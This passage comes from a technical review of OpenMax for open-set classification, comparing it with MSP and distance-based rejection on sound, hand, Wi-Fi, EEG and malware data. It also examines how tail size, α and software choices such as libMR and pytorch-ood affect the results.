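An acoustic scene is the kind of place a recording comes from, such as an office or the metro. Most earlier systems for open-set scene classification used a plain threshold to reject unfamiliar scenes. *Deep Learning Based Open Set Acoustic Scene Classification* (Kwiatkowska, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2020) compared that approach with OpenMax on data from DCASE 2019, a sound-classification competition. Ten scenes were known, and all other recordings formed a single unknown class.

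They converted each ten-second recording into a spectrogram, which gives the loudness of 256 frequency bands at 862 points in time. A small convolutional network with about 70,000 parameters then classified the spectrograms. Without rejecting any recordings as unknown, it labelled 71.5% of the recordings from known scenes correctly.

Kwiatkowska and colleagues applied the standard OpenMax calculation, with a mix of Euclidean and cosine distance. They don't report the tail size or α.

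Their own method adds an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. This one receives a recording together with a label. It learns to reproduce the recording when the label is right and to output silence when the label is wrong. For a new recording, it receives the classifier's predicted label, and the system rejects the recording if the reconstruction is poor. The results in percent were:

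| Rule | Known recordings labelled correctly | Unknown recordings rejected | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, threshold 0.5 | 63.8 | 35.9 | 49.9 |
| MSP, threshold 0.6 | 55.3 | 56.5 | 55.9 |
| MSP, threshold 0.7 | 45.8 | 76.2 | 61.0 |
| OpenMax | 46.7 | 60.9 | 53.8 |
| Autoencoder | 60.2 | 70.4 | 65.3 |

The competition ranked systems by the average in the last column. A system that rejected every recording would score 50%, and OpenMax scored less than four points above that. MSP with a threshold of 0.7 correctly labelled almost the same share of known recordings as OpenMax and rejected 15 percentage points more of the unknown ones.

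The methods rank differently by AUROC, which was 68.7% for MSP, 71.1% for OpenMax and 85.5% for the autoencoder. Kwiatkowska and colleagues suggest that the competition's measure favours MSP because a higher threshold can artificially raise the share of unknown recordings rejected. But this doesn't explain why MSP rejected more unknown recordings at nearly the same accuracy on known scenes. OpenMax may have done better at other thresholds, or it may have mislabelled some known recordings, which AUROC doesn't measure. Kwiatkowska and colleagues call the difference between MSP and OpenMax negligible and say that a threshold could be the simpler choice.

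They also trained a second classifier, using examples of the unknown class as an eleventh category. With this classifier, OpenMax rejected 74.8% of the unknown recordings but labelled only 38.9% of the known ones correctly, for an average of 56.8%. MSP with a threshold of 0.7 averaged 57.6%. Both did worse than the autoencoder did without any unknown examples, but the autoencoder is about 20 times the size of the classifier.

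### Identifying people by their hands

A hand-tracking sensor can record the positions of the palm and finger joints without a camera image. Moharrer, Cifani and colleagues (2026), in *Subject-Level Unknown-Identity Identification from Leap Motion Controller 2 Hand Landmarks*, used these measurements to identify people. Their dataset has 21 people making 17 hand poses each. Each person is a class, so a person missing from the training data is an unknown class. They ran the experiment 21 times, leaving a different person out of the training data each time.

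They chose a rejection threshold by temporarily leaving out a second person and looking for the setting at which the two kinds of error were equally common. They then applied it to the person who was really unknown. This answers the text researchers' objection that tuning OpenMax requires unknown examples.

They compared OpenMax on a small neural network with two other methods. One uses the same type of network and measures the cosine distance to the nearest class centre, without a Weibull fit. The other applies MSP to Extra Trees, a collection of 200 partly random decision trees. The results in percent, with standard deviations over the 21 rounds, were:

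| Method | Closed-set accuracy | Unknown person's records rejected | Known people's records rejected | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra Trees with MSP | 99.49 ± 0.06 | 85.13 ± 7.71 | 8.32 ± 1.70 | 95.71 ± 1.93 |
| Network with class centres | 94.78 ± 0.25 | 73.42 ± 6.70 | 25.23 ± 1.86 | 80.96 ± 4.04 |
| Network with OpenMax | 95.10 ± 0.28 | 73.39 ± 7.80 | 25.38 ± 1.80 | 80.70 ± 4.58 |

OpenMax performed almost identically to a simple distance from the class centres, and paired tests found no significant difference on any of four measures. On these data, the Weibull fit and the transfer of score to an unknown class apparently gave no improvement over the distance alone.

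Extra Trees did far better, but Moharrer and colleagues did not try MSP on the neural network, so we can't tell how much of the lead comes from the classifier. The lead may also be exaggerated, because they trained on the known people's records and evaluated on the complete dataset, which seems to include those records. Decision trees can nearly memorise their training data, which would make them unusually confident about the known people.

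The OpenMax system would also raise many false alarms. If everyone contributed the same number of records, about 5% of them came from the unknown person. Only about one in eight of the records OpenMax rejected would then belong to that person, which gives an F1 of roughly 0.22 for the unknown class. The published macro F1 of 81.1% does not reflect this low score because it averages the unknown class with 20 known ones.

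### Wi-Fi devices

Small manufacturing differences leave traces in a radio transmitter's signal. Radio fingerprinting identifies the device by these traces, which are hard to copy exactly. Each authorised device is a known class, and any other device belongs to an unknown class.

In *C2T-OpenMax*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026; not the Zhang group that worked on user requests) tested this on Wi-Fi signals collected at nine locations over about a year. Their network's input is the change in the signal's strength and phase on the way to the receiver. Following an earlier method, they added training examples with simulated signal paths and noise to prepare the network for new surroundings.

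They argue that these extra examples harm OpenMax. The network may barely classify a heavily distorted example correctly, but OpenMax then uses it like any other. Such examples can shift the class average and lengthen the tail, so the system accepts inputs it should reject.

Their version, C2T-OpenMax, adds a term to the training loss that pulls each device's feature vectors towards a common centre. It also restricts the class average and the Weibull fit to examples for which the trained network gives the right device a probability above 0.8. The fit uses the largest 5% of the remaining distances, so the tail size varies with the size of the class.

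With 15 known and four unknown devices, the accuracy in percent, counting correct rejections, was:

| Location | MSP | OpenMax | C2T-OpenMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 and P2 | 85.83 | 85.90 | 95.70 |
| P3 | 83.21 | 82.82 | 86.14 |
| P4 | 79.24 | 79.64 | 80.46 |
| P5 | 69.99 | 69.18 | 90.26 |
| P6 | 85.48 | 84.21 | 96.35 |
| P7 | 70.87 | 71.33 | 87.38 |
| P8 | 75.95 | 75.12 | 93.46 |
| P9 | 70.41 | 69.56 | 84.61 |

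Ordinary OpenMax beats MSP in three of the eight rows and trails it in five, averaging 77.2% to MSP's 77.6%. OpenMax also ends with a probability threshold, and if most of its rejections came from that threshold, the two methods would make mostly the same decisions.

C2T-OpenMax scores higher than both everywhere, but its lead over ordinary OpenMax is less than a point at P4, where many reflected copies of the signal overlap. ARPL, the training method that had only small effects in the ImageNet experiments, averages 84.8% here, compared with 89.3% for C2T-OpenMax.

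A further test, with 12 known and seven unknown devices, separates the two changes:

| Version | Accuracy (%) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary OpenMax | 83.60 | 0.902 |
| With the extra training term | 88.25 | 0.953 |
| With selected examples for the fit | 90.73 | 0.975 |
| With both | 95.91 | 0.991 |

Selecting the examples doesn't change the network, so the 7.1-point gain in the third row must come from the class averages and the Weibull fits. OpenMax's results can therefore depend heavily on which training examples it uses. The test doesn't show whether the better averages or the shorter tails mattered more.

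Zhang and colleagues used the same split of known and unknown devices across the locations and reported no measure of spread. A different split could produce quite different scores. According to *Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors for Open-Set RF Fingerprinting* (2026), earlier results in this field were highly sensitive to which transmitters were authorised and which were unknown.

Signals from different radio devices differ only slightly, so *Deep Open Set Identification for RF Devices* (2021) combines OpenMax with meta-learning, which trains a network to learn new tasks quickly.

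### When a new person or place looks like a new class

Suppose a system learns ten hand gestures from Anna and Ben, and Carla then makes an eleventh. If the system rejects her gesture, the cause may be the new gesture or the new person. Testing the system on Carla making a familiar gesture and Anna making the new one would separate these explanations.

The known and unknown Wi-Fi devices were the same at every location, so the results directly measure the effect of location. Ordinary OpenMax scored 85.9% at the locations used for development but only 69.2% at P5 and 69.6% at P9. MSP fell by nearly as much. OpenMax still scored 84.2% at P6, so not every new location lowers the score much. These figures don't show whether the errors at P5 and P9 came from rejecting authorised devices, confusing them with each other or accepting unknown ones.

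Kwiatkowska and colleagues expected a similar problem with sound. They suggested testing on recordings from a second dataset, but said this would require extra techniques because a different recording device could distort the results.

Researchers can avoid confusing differences between people with differences between classes by using the same people for training and testing. *Towards Open-Set Myoelectric Gesture Recognition via Dual-Perspective Inconsistency Learning* (2024), which includes OpenMax in its comparison, does this with electrical signals from muscles. In one of its four datasets, the training data contain the first two repetitions of each known gesture and the test data contain the third. Everyone appears in both, so the new gestures come from people already in the training data. But this design can't show how the system would handle a new user.

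The Weibull fit assumes independent samples, and the muscle signals can badly violate that assumption. The system cuts the signal into 200-millisecond windows that start every 50 milliseconds, so neighbouring windows share most of their data. Twenty consecutive windows cover only 1.15 seconds, so with a tail size of 20, the whole tail for a gesture could come from one unusual muscle contraction.

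In *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification*, Bakhtiarvand, Boult and colleagues (2026) directly measured the effect of new people on brain-signal classification. They compared seven rejection rules but not OpenMax, which Boult co-invented, so we don't know how it would do on this test. Their design is still useful for judging experiments that include OpenMax.

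The data are 15-second segments of brain recordings (electroencephalograms, or EEGs) from 206 people with epilepsy. The classes are seizure types, with four known types that each had at least 12 patients and four rarer unknown types. Bakhtiarvand and colleagues kept everyone in the known-class test data out of training. They also left out each known type in turn and checked whether the rules could detect it. Some people had several types of seizure, so the left-out type sometimes came from a person whose other seizures were in the training data.

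For the two types with enough such people, the AUROCs were:

| Left-out seizure type | Rule | New people | People in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalised, non-specific | Energy | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Generalised, non-specific | GHOST | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Focal, non-specific | Energy | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Focal, non-specific | GHOST | 0.50 | 0.53 |

The energy rule combines all the logits into one score. For generalised seizures, both rules detected the left-out type better in new people. Bakhtiarvand and colleagues conclude that the rules may partly be detecting the new person rather than the new type. This pattern did not appear for focal seizures.

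Their first column may be fairer than they suggest, because both the known and unknown seizures behind the 0.60 figure came from new people. The 0.51 figure is probably lower because an unfamiliar seizure looks more familiar when it comes from a familiar person. The test would be misleading if the known examples came from familiar people and the unknown ones from new people, because a method could then get a high AUROC without detecting anything about the class.

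All seven rules performed poorly. On the four rarer types, the best had an AUROC of 0.66 and MSP had 0.55. OpenMax would probably perform poorly too, because each network had only three known classes, so it would have only three logits for measuring distance.

### Malware families and network attacks

Malware comes in families of related programs, and new families keep appearing. Hassen and Chan (2018), in *Learning a Neural-network-based Representation for Open Set Recognition*, treated each family as a class and described each program by the calls between its functions. For 10,260 Windows programs, they arranged each program's calls in a 63-by-63 table and passed it to a convolutional network as if it were an image. They also used a simpler network on 986 Android programs. Each collection contained nine families, six known and three unknown.

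Hassen and Chan mainly object that OpenMax measures distances from class averages, although ordinary training doesn't directly encourage a network to keep those distances short. Their method trains the network to minimise the average squared distance between examples and their class average, minus the squared distance between the two closest class averages. It then rejects an input that lies farther from the nearest average than 99% of the training examples do. As a baseline, they applied the same rejection rule to a network with ordinary training.

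Their method had a significantly higher F1 than both OpenMax and the baseline on both malware collections, over three random choices of known families and ten networks for each choice. It also did better on handwritten digits. They plot OpenMax's scores without listing the numbers, but they explain where OpenMax failed.

OpenMax did especially badly on the Android programs because it rejected many members of the smaller known families. New members of these families lay farther from the class average than the training examples did. The baseline made the opposite mistake and accepted too many programs from unknown families. Each Android family had at least 40 programs, and about three quarters of them were used for training. In a family of 40, a tail size of 20 would cover two thirds of the training examples, but Hassen and Chan don't say what tail size they used. The result is consistent with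 two weaknesses of the Weibull fit, which needs large classes and relies on training distances that may be too short for new inputs.

Hassen and Chan also found that combining Euclidean and cosine distance worked much better than Euclidean distance alone, whereas Bendale and Boult had seen only a marginal difference on ImageNet. Hassen and Chan used networks with six logits instead of 1,000, so if they also divided the Euclidean distance by 200, the angle between the vectors would have made up most of the combined distance. The angle may be the better measure for such small networks.

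With their own networks, one distance limit for all classes was consistently more accurate than a separate limit for each. The way these networks are trained probably makes distances more comparable between classes, so separate limits may only add noise, especially for small families.

In network traffic, the known classes are normal activity and familiar types of attack. An unknown class could be a new type of attack, but it could also be harmless. *Open Set Intrusion Recognition for Fine-Grained Attack Categorization* (2017) notes that, in intrusion detection generally, nobody can list every variation of harmless behaviour in advance. An "unknown" label from OpenMax therefore means that the traffic is unfamiliar, not necessarily that it is an attack.

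*VAEMax* (2024) combines OpenMax with a variational autoencoder to detect new network attacks. Other intrusion detectors use extreme value theory without OpenMax. Sagar and colleagues describe one by Yang and colleagues that fits a generalised Pareto distribution to an autoencoder's reconstruction errors. That detector's performance is weak evidence of how well OpenMax works, because it fits a different distribution to a different quantity.

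### How the experiments compare

The four main experiments differ in how much they vary the unknown classes and in what they compare with OpenMax:

| Experiment | Unknown classes | Measure of spread | Closest comparison without a Weibull fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound (Kwiatkowska and colleagues) | One, fixed | None | MSP on the same network |
| Hands (Moharrer and colleagues) | A different person in each of 21 rounds | Standard deviations and paired tests | Distance to class centres, on the same type of network |
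| Wi-Fi (Zhang and colleagues) | Four in one test, one to seven in another | None | MSP |
| Malware (Hassen and Chan) | Three random choices of families | Significance tests over 30 runs | Distance threshold on a similar network |

It helps to vary the unknown class because results can depend on which class is chosen. In the hand experiment, the share of the unknown person's records that OpenMax rejected had a standard deviation of 7.8 points across the people used as the unknown. On the sound data, OpenMax led MSP by 2.4 points of AUROC with a single unknown class, and a different unknown class might easily have reversed the order. In the Wi-Fi test with one to seven unknown devices, adding a device didn't always make the task harder, because some unknown devices resemble the known ones more than others do.

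None of the experiments isolates the effect of the Weibull curve. Comparing OpenMax with MSP changes the distance measure, the curve and the transfer of score together. A cleaner test would keep everything else and replace the Weibull value F with the fraction of tail distances that the input's distance from the class average exceeds. For example, an input farther from the average than 15 of the 20 tail distances would get 0.75. If the results stayed the same, the curve would be unnecessary.

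The hand experiment comes closest, since its class-centre method drops both the curve and the transfer of score. But that method also uses cosine distance alone, so a worse distance measure could have offset a benefit from the curve. The Wi-Fi experiment keeps the curve and changes only the examples used to fit it and to compute the class averages. That made a difference of 7.1 points, far more than the gap between OpenMax and MSP at any location, although the two tests used different numbers of known and unknown devices.

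## Settings and software that change the result

OpenMax's results depend on the tail size, α, the distance measure and which training examples it uses. Bendale and Boult varied the first three on ImageNet, and the values they preferred suited a network with 1,000 classes and roughly 1,000 or more training images per class. The text researchers who used OpenMax as a baseline ran it with default settings on classes with far fewer examples.

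### The parameter studies on ImageNet

In the supplement to their paper, Bendale and Boult tried tails of 10, 20, 25, 30, 40 and 50 distances per class. With larger tails, OpenMax rejected more photographs from unknown classes and more fooling images, and it did better than thresholded softmax at every size. But it also rejected more images from known classes. Beyond a tail of 20, these added errors outweighed the gain and the F-measure fell.

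A larger tail includes less extreme distances, so F starts to rise closer to the class average. In the dog example, OpenMax began to reject at F ≈ 0.34. If the curve fits well, about 66% of the tail lies beyond that point. For the class with 1,224 correctly classified images, about 7 images lie beyond it with a tail of 10, 13 with a tail of 20, and 33 with a tail of 50. Even 33 is less than 3% of the class, although new images may lie farther from the average than training images do.

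Bendale and Boult chose the tail size by F-measure, because judging only by the rejection of unknown images would always favor the largest tail. The differences in F-measure are small. Their graphs run only from 0.53 to 0.60, and AlexNet without any rejection scores about 0.53. They don't list the values behind the curves, so it is hard to tell how much better a tail of 20 is than one of 25.

For α, the graphs compare only 5 and 10, and 10 gave the higher F-measure. Bendale and Boult report almost no gain above 10, probably because the lower-ranked classes have very small logits. This explanation makes sense for 1,000 classes, where the top ten are only 1%, but it may not hold for 20. Raising α adds classes to the calculation and also takes more score from the classes OpenMax was already revising. For example, OpenMax multiplies the adjustment for the second-ranked class by 0.8 when α is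 5 and by 0.9 when α is 10.

The combined Euclidean-cosine distance did marginally better than either distance alone. The comparison is rough because the graphs may not show results for the same images. Those for the separate distances are labelled "open set", while the one for the combined distance is labelled "fooling detector". Cosine distance did nearly as well as the others despite leaving an infinite cone of open space, so apparently few test images lay in the direction of a known class but too far out. The choice of distance mattered much more for the malware networks, which had only six logits.

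### A class with 50 sentences

In a class with 1,000 correctly classified images, a tail of 20 contains the most distant 2%. In a class with 50 sentences, it contains 40% if the network classifies them all correctly, and half of the remaining sentences if it misclassifies 10. A tail that large starts at or just beyond the median distance, so it is no longer a tail in any useful sense.

Reducing the tail size leads to a different problem, as the number of distances in the top 2% or 5% of a class shows:

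| Correctly classified examples | Share in a tail of 20 | Distances in the top 2% | Distances in the top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2% | 20 | 50 |
| 400 | 5% | 8 | 20 |
| 100 | 20% | 2 | 5 |
| 50 | 40% | 1 | 2 or 3 |

One distance is not enough to estimate a curve's scale and shape. Five distances would already be 10% of a class of 50 sentences, but by the formula for the generalised Pareto distribution, the standard error of the shape would still be about 0.45, twice as large as with 20 distances. No tail for this class is small enough to contain only extreme distances and also large enough for a stable fit. The intents in CLINC, with 100 training requests each, have much the same problem.

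MetaMax, Lyu's method based on the logits of the losing classes, has more values to fit. With five classes, 50 correctly classified sentences provide 200 such logits, so the largest 20 are only the top 10%. But the four logits from each sentence are not independent.

Instead of fitting a curve, a developer with so few examples could compare a new input's distance with all 50 training distances and reject it if, for example, it exceeds 48 of them. This might work nearly as well, since a plain distance from the class average matched OpenMax in the hand experiment.

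### A network with five classes

With five classes, α cannot be 10 because there are only five logits to revise. Depending on the implementation, the code might stop with an error, reduce α to 5, or revise all five logits while keeping the rank weights meant for ten.

The last two options can produce different decisions. Suppose an input has logits of 5, 3, 2, 1 and 0. It is typical of the top class (F = 0.05) and far from the averages of the other four (F = 0.95 for each).

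| Setting | Probability of the top class | Probability of "unknown" | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax alone | 0.83 | – | Accept |
| α = 1 | 0.78 | 0.01 | Accept |
| α = 3 | 0.81 | 0.11 | Accept |
| α = 5 | 0.64 | 0.32 | Accept |
| Five logits, weights for α = 10 | 0.43 | 0.55 | Reject |

With α = 5, the top class loses 0.05 × 5 = 0.25, the second loses 0.8 × 0.95 × 3 = 2.28, the third 0.6 × 0.95 × 2 = 1.14 and the fourth 0.4 × 0.95 × 1 = 0.38. The fifth loses nothing because its score is already 0. These losses add up to a score of 4.05 for the unknown class, just below the top class's 4.75. With α = 10, the weights for the second, third and fourth classes rise to 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The unknown score is then 5.00, which exceeds 4.75, so OpenMax rejects an ordinary input.

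Nearly all of that unknown score comes from classes other than the top one. Here α = 5 includes every class, whereas α = 10 on ImageNet leaves out 990. A small α may be a better starting point for a network of this size. With α = 1, OpenMax uses only the distance from the top class and can still reject outliers. If F for the top class were 0.90 instead of 0.05, "unknown" would have a probability of 0.73.

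### Tuning with examples of the unknown

Bendale and Boult describe a grid search that tries combinations of the threshold ε, the tail size η and α on training images plus a sample of images from unknown classes, then keeps the combination with the highest F-measure. They defend using unknown images by saying that the search only sets the method's overall scale and sensitivity. They believe no experiment could find the best threshold for every possible unknown input.

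This defence has some merit. Three numbers can't describe what a teapot looks like. Some calibration is also unavoidable, since adding a constant to every logit changes how readily OpenMax rejects. Bendale and Boult did not use fooling images to choose the threshold ε, so the good results on those images don't come from fitting ε to them.

The three settings can still carry information about how far away the unknown inputs lie and how common they are. Suppose a lenient setting rejects 50% of unknown inputs and 5% of known ones, while a strict setting rejects 80% and 20%. Assume that the classifier labels every known input it accepts correctly. The number of correct decisions would be:

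| Test inputs | Lenient setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| 100 known, 100 unknown | 145 | 160 |
| 100 known, 10 unknown | 100 | 88 |

Someone who tunes on the first mix will choose the strict setting, which is the worse choice if unknown inputs are rare in use. Tuning on a sample with the same mix as the test gives OpenMax an advantage it may not have in use. Text researchers object more broadly that tuning OpenMax requires any unknown examples at all.

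It is also not entirely clear how Bendale and Boult chose a tail size of 20. In the main paper, they say they estimated it repeatedly on a small set of held-out data. In the supplement, they justify it with F-measure graphs that include validation, fooling and unknown images. The graphs may only have confirmed an earlier choice. If the graphs guided the choice and used the same images as the main test, the reported gain is somewhat overstated. Softmax was also given its best threshold, which would offset part of this.

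Known classes can stand in for unknown ones. Bendale and Boult mention a version of this called cross-class validation, which they had used in earlier work to set a single distance limit. A developer with 20 known classes could train a network on 16 and treat the other four as unknown, repeat this until every class has been held out once, and then train the final network on all 20. This requires training five extra networks, so OpenMax loses some of the convenience of working with an already trained one. Leaving the four classes out of only the Weibull fits wouldn't be enough, because the network would already have learned to recognise them.

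The settings may not transfer perfectly, because the final network has 20 logits instead of 16 and its distances may differ. The stand-ins may also be unlike the real unknown inputs. Four held-out banking intents resemble the remaining ones much more than a question about the weather does, so a setting strict enough to catch those intents might reject too many ordinary requests. With only two or three known classes, holding any out leaves almost nothing to train on.

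The developer can also tune using known inputs alone, by holding out some examples of each known class and choosing settings that reject, for instance, 5% of them. Bendale and Boult describe a similar idea for their simpler rule, in which 90% of the training data would have almost no chance of rejection. The user can understand such a target, but it doesn't determine how many unknown inputs the model accepts. Many combinations of ε, η and α will meet it, so the developer has to set two of them some other way.

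Reporting AUROC avoids the choice of a threshold, but η and α still affect the result because they change how inputs are ranked. In *Evaluating the Practical Utility of Confidence-score based Techniques*, Khosla and Gangadharaiah (2022) report that distance-based methods achieve strong AUROCs on user requests, but that their thresholds are difficult to choose.

OpenOOD, a software package for comparing out-of-distribution detectors, can tune a method's settings by searching a list of values using validation data with both known and outlying inputs. This search is off by default, so two people could run the same package on the same data and report different scores for a method if only one of them turned it on.

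### Differences between Weibull fits

Bendale and Boult note that libMR fits Weibull curves slightly differently from other common software, such as MATLAB's wblfit function, and include a short tutorial on the differences. They don't report how much the choice of software changes OpenMax's results.

One place where programmers can easily go wrong is the shift τ. According to the documentation for libMR, packages such as R and MATLAB can do the same work, but it is tricky to keep track of how the data have been moved or flipped. The earlier example of a curve had τ = 10, λ = 2 and κ = 2, which gives F = 0.22 at a distance of 11. If a programmer fits the shifted distances but forgets to shift the new one, the calculation becomes

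1 − exp(−(11/2)²) ≈ 1

and an input that should count as fairly ordinary looks like an extreme outlier. Almost every input would have this problem, so the mistake would probably be noticeable. A smaller difference, such as starting the curve at a slightly different distance, could easily go unnoticed.

libMR is also old. piwheels' *libmr*, a page on a site that distributes Python packages, dates the latest version, 0.1.9, to 30 May 2018 and listed nothing newer in May 2026. The Python package index offers it only as source code, which users have to compile.

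Older documentation for pytorch-ood (also written PyTorch-OOD), a library of out-of-distribution detectors, warned that OpenMax needed libmr, "which is broken at the moment". Users had to install Cython and NumPy first, then libmr by hand. Since this was enough to make it work, the fault seems to have been in the installation and not in the Weibull calculation.

The warning no longer applies. Safety's *Pytorch-ood*, a page of the library's release notes, lists the removal of the libmr dependency under version 0.1.7, and the requirements for version 0.3.0 don't include libmr. But the example for version 0.3.0, PyTorch-OOD's *OpenMax*, still shows the warning, so a reader could reasonably conclude that the method is unusable. It is unclear from the release note what replaced libmr or whether the new fits match the old ones.

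OpenOOD still has users install libmr separately. The two packages may therefore fit slightly different curves to the same distances, though both results are called OpenMax. Researchers who report an OpenMax score should name the package and its version.

### Defaults and outputs

The settings also differ between the original experiments and pytorch-ood, and even within pytorch-ood:

| Source of the settings | Tail size | α | Weight of Euclidean distance |
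|---|---|---|---|
| Original ImageNet experiments | 20 | 10 | Not given in the paper |
| pytorch-ood defaults | 25 | 10 | 1.0 |
| pytorch-ood example for CIFAR-10 | 25 | 5 | 0.5 |

CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so the default tail size of 25 is about 0.5% of each class. For a class with 50 sentences, the same tail size would be half of the examples. An α of 5 covers half of CIFAR-10's ten classes, whereas Bendale and Boult's choice covered 1% of the classes in their data.

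The Euclidean weight could matter a lot. pytorch-ood describes its setting only as a weight for the Euclidean distance. If the software multiplies the plain distance by this weight, the default of 1.0 makes the Euclidean term 200 times larger than in shrtCKT's code, which divides the distance by 200. The teapot was at a Euclidean distance of 10 and a cosine distance of about 1.26 from the average dog, so its total would be about 11.26 instead of 1.31, and the cosine distance would make up about a tenth of the total instead of nearly all of it.

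The output differs too. Bendale and Boult's calculation produces N + 1 probabilities, whereas pytorch-ood returns only the score for "unknown".

This follows from a general design decision. In *PyTorch-OOD*, Kirchheim, Filax and Ortmeier (2022) treat detection as a yes-or-no question and assume that every detector gives each input one outlier score. They say OpenMax might not fit this assumption, but argue that most methods can be adapted. PyTorch-OOD's *General Information* repeats the point for users.

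A single score is enough to calculate an AUROC, but not to make the full OpenMax decision. With only that score, the user has to take the label from the original network, and it can differ from OpenMax's choice because OpenMax often reorders the classes. The user also can't apply OpenMax's second reason for rejection, a low probability for the winning class.

It also matters whether the score is taken before or after the final softmax. The pytorch-ood documentation calls its score a pseudo-activation, which is Bendale and Boult's term for the unknown class's score before softmax. The two versions can rank inputs differently. In the five-class example with α = 5, the unknown class had a score of 4.05 but a probability of only 0.32, because the top class scored even higher. If an outlier has logits of 2, 0, 0, 0 and 0, and F is 1 for the top class, the unknown class gets a score of only 2 but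 a probability of 0.60. The first input looks more unusual by score, but the second does by probability. The choice can therefore change the AUROC even if the network and all other settings stay the same.

### A fair test on new data

The following procedure is for someone who wants to find out whether OpenMax works on a new kind of data.

1. Set aside the final unknown classes before tuning anything, and repeat the test with several random choices of classes. With an earlier text method, replacing one known newsgroup with another changed the F1 for the unknown class by almost 0.4.
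2. Take the known and unknown test inputs from the same people, places and devices, or take both from equally unfamiliar ones. In the seizure study, detectors may partly have responded to a new patient instead of a new type of seizure.
3. Count the classes and the correctly classified training examples in each, then choose η and α. This avoids a "tail" that contains 40% of a class, or an α of 10 for five classes.
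4. Check the software on a few inputs worked out by hand. An input far from its class average should lose more score than one close to it, which the weight formula printed in the 2016 paper gets backwards. Use one convention for the constant added to the logits, and record the package version, the distance weights and the type of output.
5. Tune on known classes held out as stand-ins, with about as many unknown inputs as the system is likely to meet. A setting chosen on an even mix can be the wrong one when unknown inputs are rare. Try neighbouring tail sizes as well, since a result that depends on one exact value may not last.
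6. Run MSP, the highest-logit rule and a plain distance from the class average on the same network, with the same opportunity for tuning. The plain distance matched OpenMax in the hand experiment. Don't copy baseline scores from an earlier paper, because DOC's accuracy on BANKING rose by 13 points when the same group ran it again.
7. At the chosen threshold, report how many known inputs the system rejects, how many it mislabels and how many unknown inputs it accepts, and give the AUROC as well. On urban sounds, OpenMax had a higher AUROC than MSP but made worse decisions. On CLINC, the published scores don't reveal whether OpenMax was rejecting known requests or mislabelling them when its F1 fell.
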